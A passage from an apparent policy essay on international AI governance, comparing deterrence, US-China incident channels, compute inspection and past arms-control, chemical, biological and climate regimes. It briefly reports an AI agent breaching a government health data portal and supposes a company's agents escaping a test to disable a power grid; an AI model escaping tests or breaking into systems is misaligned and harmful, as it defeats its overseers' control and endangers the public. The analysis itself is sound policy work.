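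Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often the same, so checking one would expose secrets about the other. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognizable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks. This might help armies avoid misunderstandings, but it would not help Beijing find out how close a civilian laboratory in California is to superintelligence.

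Contributors to that collection also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, which a faster, more open race could shorten. Miles Brundage thinks speed invites disaster. Each worries about a different one of Fearon's causes of war. Kreps's advice would reduce mistakes about who is ahead, but the model supports Brundage, because a faster race can make a tolerable shift in power so rapid that a rival would fight to prevent it.

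The rival must also be able to do lasting damage. As with Iraq's reactor, the people and the knowledge would survive an attack, and a company can keep copies of a trained model in several places. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the arrangement as first proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. It would need some level of AI progress that rivals could detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence.

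Better security for AI projects could increase the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. An agency that helped companies secure their models against theft, as several proposals recommend, would unintentionally remove cyberattacks and sabotage as milder options.

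The threat also has to reach the people who make the decisions. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that private companies make many of the important AI decisions in the United States. It expects the US government to take more control if China starts sabotaging AI projects. A government that already had the power to stop a training run, for example through licensing, would be better able to respond before an attack.

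In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an overwhelming advantage. They argue that the temptation to sabotage will exist whatever anyone writes about it, so governments should try to make the situation more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who simply dislike the threats. But most of the stability would have to come from clear limits and reliable information, which makes the plan look like an argument for inspection.

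Some analysts prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want the United States to prepare to counter new AI-enabled forces whatever happens in the race. In the model's terms, good defences raise q2, the declining state's later chance of winning. A government can build these defences without an agreement, though its rival may be unable to tell which preparations are purely defensive.

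### One state's climate and another's

Conflict over solar geoengineering is even more speculative. No state has tried to cool the planet, so there are no past wars over it to examine.

Suppose one country wants 1 °C of cooling and another wants only 0.2 °C. If the first releases enough particles for a full degree, the second could in principle release a strong greenhouse gas to cancel most of the effect, though nobody has shown that this would work at the scale required. The first could then release more particles, and both would spend more and more without either getting the temperature it wanted. Economists who have modelled this kind of contest find that it can also end in an agreement, since a country that expects its neighbour to undo its work has less reason to start alone.

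A government could also attack the aircraft or their bases, but the masked warming would then return and harm the attacker too. An attack becomes less attractive the longer the cooling goes on, so a government that strongly objected would have most reason to act at the start. The state doing the cooling would struggle to reassure the others by promising to stop later, because that promise would become harder to keep every year.

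Disputes over blame could be more dangerous than the temperature itself. If the monsoon failed a year after the flights began, a government might blame the flights, and scientists might need years to establish whether it was right. An agency that measured the effects and published its data could help calm such a dispute, if governments had accepted its methods beforehand.

States would probably protest before using force, because the flights would be hard to hide, their effect would build up gradually, and a government could stop them. States have quarrelled over shared rivers for generations but have rarely fought a war over water alone. When a small American company released balloons in Mexico to test the idea, Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments.

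### The US-China channel and the UN's work on military AI

Governments have done more about accidents and misunderstandings than about the shift in power. The United States and China first agreed to discuss the dangers of AI when their presidents met near San Francisco in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the talks that followed in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back.

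In November 2024 the two presidents nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed the danger that a state fearing a sudden first strike might let machines launch its weapons. The Soviet Union had built a partly automatic system for retaliation, known as "dead hand". But the 2024 agreement did not provide for verification, so each side has to take the other's word.

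Early in Trump's second term, his officials showed little interest in continuing the talks. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Five days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits.

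The American and Chinese official texts are almost identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI" (both texts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which office would answer it.

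VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

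If an American company's agents escaped from a test and disabled part of China's power grid, Chinese leaders would want to know at once whether Washington had ordered it. A quick message might stop them from retaliating, but only if someone in Washington knew what had happened. After the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI took about a week to find out what had happened. As Triolo points out, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to warn each other.

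Chinese leaders would also have to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too, and Fearon shows why the other side may learn nothing from a statement that a government could make falsely without penalty. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince Chinese leaders, the United States would need to provide evidence, such as records of the agents' activity that Chinese experts could examine. Those records might reveal the company's secrets or weaknesses in its security, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives depends on how the two sides protect such information.

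Even a good channel would not solve the commitment problem, because it would not slow either country's progress. Trump said after the summit that the United States would not share its AI advances with China, because the United States was far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

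In November Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods could make it harder for either side to misread the other's results, though it would not reveal how far ahead either side was.

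The channel also leaves out every other country. Since the UN's new AI bodies do not cover military uses, other governments have mainly the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which runs a centre and a forum on military AI. It can explain the technology to officials who have no experts of their own and let rival armies discuss how they use it. But it has no power to inspect a data centre or a weapon, and a government that wants to keep its military AI secret can say nothing at the meetings.

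## Inspection: what nuclear, chemical and biological arms control show

A treaty can oblige a government to admit inspectors. Inspection usually follows six steps. The government declares what it has, gives inspectors access to its sites and lets them take measurements. The inspectors' organization compares the results with the declaration and reaches a finding. If it finds cheating, it refers the case to a more powerful body, usually the UN Security Council, which can impose a penalty. A weakness at one step can make the others ineffective. Accurate measurements at a declared factory don't reveal weapons at an undeclared one, and proof of cheating does little to deter it if a veto blocks the penalty.

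### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first plan for controlling nuclear technology relied on inspection as little as possible. In early 1946 a US committee concluded that inspectors could not safely police national nuclear industries, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any government found running such a plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it intended.

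The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946, adding a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls afterwards. Either order required one side to give something up first and trust the other to follow. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

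*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss this failure. One attributes it to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Another concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make US dominance permanent. They had reason to, since the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb while everyone else promised not to acquire it. Chinese leaders would see a proposal to freeze frontier AI at its present level in much the same way.

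When the IAEA began work in 1957, it helped states to use nuclear energy and checked only the plants and material that they placed under its supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that gave up nuclear weapons had to let the agency check all their nuclear material. In return, they got a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five do not have to accept inspection, although each allows some at civilian sites.

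One of the works that Hatz reviews argues that this treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore an awkward model for an agreement on frontier AI, which would have to restrain the two leading states rather than those behind them.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty only partly explains the low number, because many states also relied on American protection or found a bomb too expensive. But it gave each of these states some assurance that its neighbours were not building one.

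### How nuclear inspectors work, and where they fail

A state gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear sites and the material at each. Inspectors visit, count and weigh the material, check seals and cameras, and take samples. A bomb needs a minimum amount of a rare, radioactive material, which gives these inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, a figure that has not changed for decades.

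Even so, inspectors cannot measure the material at a large plant exactly. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, and checks such plants often instead of waiting for the yearly total.

Undeclared sites have been a more serious weakness. Before 1991, inspectors went almost entirely to places that governments had declared. They visited the Iraqi nuclear complex at Tuwaitha about twice a year while Iraq carried on secret work in other buildings there. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its research and manufacturing and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab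 surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary.

The North Korean case had already shown how much sampling could reveal. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one round, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several rounds. North Korea refused the inspectors' request to see two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. The country froze its programme for some years under a deal with the United States, then left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem 13 years earlier but could not make any government act on it.

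South Africa is a clear success. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared years of production records with the material that remained, and eventually concluded that they could account for the material. This required a government that wanted to be believed and let the inspectors go wherever they asked.

The agency is small for this responsibility. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which is spent on inspection and related work. In the early 2020s its inspectors made about 3,000 visits a year to about 1,300 sites. An AI inspectorate of this size would cost far less than a multibillion-dollar training run, but getting permission to enter sites would be much harder than finding the money.

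### Chemical weapons

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention bans the weapons for every party, including the great powers.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian and American. Inspectors watched their destruction, which the United States completed in July 2023. In November 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* praised the convention for helping to rid the world of entire declared stockpiles. This is probably the largest achievement of any inspectorate, though it helped that the weapons were old, bulky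 and easy to count, and that most armies no longer valued them highly.

The convention also lets any party demand an inspection almost anywhere on another party's territory at short notice. The inspected state cannot refuse outright, but it may cover equipment and remove secret papers. No government has made such a demand. A false accusation would be embarrassing, and the accused government might demand an inspection in return.

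In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government, which it held responsible. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. Inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction during the country's civil war, but doubted that the declaration was complete, and Syria amended it many times.

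In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 a large majority of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto by voting to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 the parties imposed a mild penalty on Syria by suspending its right to vote in the organization.

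Inspectors got much better access only after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 more munitions were destroyed in August 2026 and that Syria has regained its rights at the OPCW. It adds that the parties still have to find and destroy the remnants of Assad's programme. Syria's original declaration was therefore false or badly incomplete, and more than a decade of inspection did not establish what it still had. But the 1,300 tonnes Assad gave up would have been far more dangerous in his hands than what he kept.

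A permanent member of the Security Council is even harder to punish. Britain accuses Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Russia denies such charges. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, and Britain, one of its main supporters, wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. An OPCW finding would carry more weight than an accusation from Britain or Ukraine, but Russia could still veto any penalty in the Security Council.

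### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, leaves out most of the six steps. Its members send each other voluntary reports, and nobody has a right to check them. A government can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

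The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

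Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's sites. They visited several civilian ones but never settled the terms for visits to military laboratories, which mattered most and which the three governments least wanted to open. The arrangement lapsed in the 1990s.

Meanwhile, members of the convention were negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials said the protocol would put company and defensive research secrets at risk without catching cheats. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some experts increasingly believe real verification may be impossible, because hostile and peaceful work can look the same.

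This may be too pessimistic. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had no nuclear-style measurements, but they noticed that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. Their questions led Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, though it still denied having put them into weapons. Most of the programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The inspectors also had wide powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. No great power would accept anything similar, and a small programme might not leave such an obvious mismatch in the records.

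On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verification, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel sees a political opportunity, but reports that no expert expects AI to close the verification gap alone and that nothing more had happened by December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* also expresses doubts.

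AI could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme, and suggest where inspectors should look. It could also help poorer governments write their yearly reports, but it cannot get inspectors into a laboratory that is closed to them. Other governments might also hesitate to give their data to an American system, or to accept accusations based on its results if they could not examine how it produced them.

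A working group of the convention's members has been discussing ways to strengthen it, but missed a target of finishing by the end of 2025, according to the reporting service CBW Events (2026). They met again in August 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a system for reviewing new science and a continuing dispute over controls on exporting biological materials. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

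Verification also remained unsettled. During the August session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft, and India asked that any verification arrangement treat all members equally (CBW Events, 2026). So less than a year after Trump's speech, his diplomats were questioning whether verification should be compulsory. The session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The group had five negotiating days left before its December deadline, and any recommendations will go to a conference in 2027.

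### What inspection gives away

The objections of 2001 were partly an excuse, but they described a real problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it helps an enemy. They think this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

A numerical version of their model shows how narrow the gap can be. Two states again divide something worth 1 in every period. Both value a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain today, so the total is worth 10. The second state may secretly build a weapon. If the first attacks before the weapon is ready, the conflict destroys 1, and the first state can expect 7 and the second 2. A finished weapon would raise the second state's expected result from 2 to 7. Each period of secret work reduces its payoff by 0.09 and has a 20% chance of success.

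Let t be the chance that inspectors detect a period of secret work that has not yet produced a weapon. A finished weapon becomes known immediately, so the cheating comes to light with probability 0.2 + 0.8t. The second state then loses its reward for complying, which can be at most 1, the amount that peace saves. Cheating does not pay if this expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

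0.9(0.2 + 0.8t) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.09, or t ≥ 0.875.

The inspectors must therefore catch the cheat at least seven times in eight. But they may also learn where the second state's defences are weak. Let W be the value of an attack to the first state once it has this knowledge. It could break the deal by taking everything now and attacking in the next period, for a total of 1 + 0.9W. The second state could expel the inspectors and start building, which would be worth −0.09 + 0.9(0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2), or 2.61. The deal must offer each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, and there is only 10 to share:

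1 + 0.9W + 2.61 ≤ 10, or W ≤ 7.1.

If inspections raise the value of an attack from 7 to 7.2, no deal is possible, however good the inspectors are at catching cheats. If inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, Coe and Vaynman's model would always allow a deal, even with a very strong temptation to cheat, because the second state could allow as much inspection as the first wanted.

Iraq is an extreme example of this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman write that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts took the obstruction and Iraq's past concealment as signs that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. The Americans did have some reason to distrust Saddam, who planned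 to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

The trade-off also affects which weapons states agree to limit. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

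Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely at them. It is also worse where other secrets are kept in the same place. Large warships are therefore much easier to limit than cyber weapons. Most biological laboratories fall near the cyber end of this scale.

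### What inspectors could count in AI

A large data centre, like a warship, is hard to hide. Belfield's threshold for supervision is 10^26 calculations. A leading AI chip from 2023 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so a run at the threshold would take 29,000 of these chips about 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would need around 40 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. Belfield expects that, if the growth in computing continues, the largest run could use 5 gigawatts by 2030, the demand of a city of a million people.

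An inspector could compare records of how many chips a company bought, how many are in its buildings, and how much electricity the buildings use. To hide a big project, the company would have to falsify all three. The US smuggling network that Gomes describes moved at least $160 million worth of chips, or some 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. Those chips would need roughly 18 months for the same run. One such network is therefore a small gap in the system, but several supplying the same buyer would be a serious gap.

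According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. Inspectors could therefore cover most of it if just these two governments consented, but only about a tenth if neither did. Smaller sites are more widely spread, and Gomes cites a count of 30 countries that had public cloud centres with AI chips.

| What inspectors might check | How they could count it | What could escape them |
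|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, visits | Smuggled chips; older chips with no record |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, building permits, visits | A project divided among ordinary-looking sites |
| Electricity | Meters and grid records | Private generators; legitimate work that uses as much power |
| Training runs | Company notices, checks on whether chips are busy | False descriptions of what the chips are doing |
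| Finished models | Lists kept by developers | Copies, which leave the original in place |
| Better algorithms | No reliable method | New methods that do the same work with fewer chips |

The comparison with nuclear material fails in the last two rows. Someone can copy a model without leaving anything missing, unlike a thief who takes a kilogram of plutonium. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face alone offered more than two million models to the public. The price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

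Better algorithms are a slower problem. If new methods cut the calculations needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough. After another such improvement, it would take 290 chips, which would fit in a server room. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly adjust the threshold. They could lower it whenever a model reached a known level on broad tests with less computing than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring in more companies and sites, until inspectors faced the same problem as in biology.

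Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, also propose building limits into chips so that a large cluster could not exceed its permitted total. They accept that some of the necessary hardware is not ready. Belfield says his plans would be much less useful if more computing stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites.

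### Access to a data centre

Inspectors would face the transparency trade-off in data centres, where the same building may be used to train a model, answer customers' questions and store a bank's records. The model is the most valuable secret there, and an inspector who copied it would have nearly everything the company had made. By contrast, a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had protection likely to stop organized cybercriminals or disloyal employees, so each additional person with access would increase the risk of theft.

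Inspectors could reduce the trade-off by measuring only what they need. Counting chips, reading an electricity meter and checking whether chips are busy all indicate the size of a project without revealing its contents. But a big data centre can use the same chips to train a model and to serve customers, so these measurements may not show which it is doing. To find out, inspectors would have to see more of the company's work.

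Later steps have gaps as well. A finding based on a model's abilities would be easier to dispute than one based on computing, because two experts can agree on how many chips a company has and still disagree about whether its model is dangerous. If inspectors referred a serious violation by an American or Chinese company to the Security Council, the company's home government could veto the penalty. The United States has not made even the first step compulsory for its own companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release but does not require it.

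### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Critics of the nuclear comparison, whose arguments Hatz collects, point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI software is also hard to detect and changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes a related difficulty for any agreement on dual-use technology, which is that governments want to limit the military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

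Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, similarly told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*). He said that advanced projects may be secret, and that the technology has many users, spreads fast and can be built into many other systems. His argument is largely right about how people use AI, but it is much weaker for the largest training runs, which a few companies carry out in buildings that are visible in satellite images.

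Hatz instead argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers clear terms for thinking about rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan, for example, is useful as a warning. This is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an agency modelled on the IAEA would work. Anyone proposing one still has to explain what its inspectors would measure and why the United States and China would let them in.

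Cooperation on nuclear safety helps somewhat to answer the second question. Hatz describes a study of American attempts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple measures were easier to share, while complex ones required close technical work and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments might likewise exchange general methods for isolating AI tests long before they let foreigners examine their best models.

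The closest nuclear precedent for the United States and China may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The IAEA was not involved. Coe and Vaynman use the negotiations as a case in which the trade-off eased and inspection became possible. Each side sent inspectors to live beside one of the other's missile factories. They mostly stayed at the gates and checked what came out, so they could count missiles without studying how the factory made them. A comparable AI agreement might put inspectors outside data centres to count the chips going in and measure the electricity used.

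The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, 18 years before the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

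## Scientific panels, limits and payments: what the climate and ozone treaties show

The missiles destroyed under that treaty belonged to governments, but private companies make most frontier AI and synthetic DNA. The ozone and climate treaties also had to change what companies do. The 1987 ozone treaty has ended nearly all use of the chemicals it first covered. Greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024, more than 30 years after governments signed the climate convention. Governments approached both problems in much the same order, asking scientists to assess the danger, negotiating limits, and arguing about who would pay poorer countries to keep to them.

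### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its member governments choose the subjects of its reports and approve an outline of each. The governments and observer organizations then nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The authors work unpaid.

For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts commented on the first draft, and experts and governments commented on the second. The authors had to address about 78,000 comments, and the IPCC publishes their responses.

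Governments then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers, line by line. Any of them can hold up a sentence, but the authors attend the meeting and can reject wording that conflicts with the full report. Governments can therefore soften or delete a finding, but they can't reverse it. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut almost three-quarters of his section of the summary by removing whatever made any one of them uncomfortable. The chapter itself stayed as written.

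A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations. But the process is slow, and a full set of reports takes six or seven years. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicized. At successive meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree even on a timetable for the next set of reports.

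Mistakes still get through all this reviewing. The IPCC claimed in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong, but the panel did not retract it until 2010. After an outside review that year, the panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

### A faster panel for AI

The UN's AI panel gives governments much less say over its findings. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 to three-year terms in February 2026. Under the Assembly resolution that created the panel, members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and report to the Assembly up to twice a year. They had full discretion over the content of their first report.

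The scientific panel on AI wrote its preliminary report of July 2026, published by the United Nations, in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions. It also counted more than 40 kinds of governance measure, from laws to company promises, but found little evidence of how well these work in practice. The panel could not say whether AI's help with individual tasks would add up to faster economic growth. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

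The report makes no policy recommendations because the panel's mandate, like the IPCC's, rules them out. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. The members do describe a dilemma for governments, which can act on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

Some experts doubted from the start that AI should have a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, a staff summary of a February 2024 workshop, contrasts the relatively stable evidence on climate change with the constant change in AI. It suggests that the UN might do better to bring national AI safety institutes together and spread good practice. A panel that only collected existing findings would always be reacting to events. The World Internet Conference's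 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a body based in Beijing, recommends the IPCC as a blueprint because its repeated assessments help governments act while the science is uncertain.

The doubt about speed is a good reason to avoid the IPCC's procedures, but a weaker objection to a panel that works differently. In September, the UN panel published its brief on the July attack on Hugging Face, while the IPCC can spend years on an outline and two drafts. But faster publication means less checking. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the annual reports allow much less time for review than the IPCC's reports do.

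Other designs try to be fast and still give governments some role. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers, but the experts keep full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups publish a draft every six months and a final version after consulting a wider expert committee. A separate advisory council could review the yearly report. Publishing drafts would let outsiders correct errors before the final version, although politicians and journalists would probably treat the drafts as findings.

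### The dispute over the AI panel's independence

At the report's launch, Guterres called the panel "fully independent" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). Others doubt this for two different reasons.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to a United Nations record. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*) and criticized "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members, as The Republic reported.

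The second doubt concerns the panel's funding and its members' interests. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not publish the amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of members' interests and did not explain how members settle disagreements. The panel criticizes companies for testing their own products, yet its report relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

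Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. When governments negotiated the panel's design, developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding it, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution left the panel to write its own rules.

The American complaint about authority is weak, because the panel cannot set or enforce any rule. The complaint about selection is stronger, because outsiders can't easily check a review done inside the UN. Tucker and colleagues ask for steps the panel could take within months, such as publishing declarations of interest and recording where members disagree. Giving governments a line-by-line veto would probably not have won over the United States, which approved the IPCC's summaries for decades before deciding to leave the organization.

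### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

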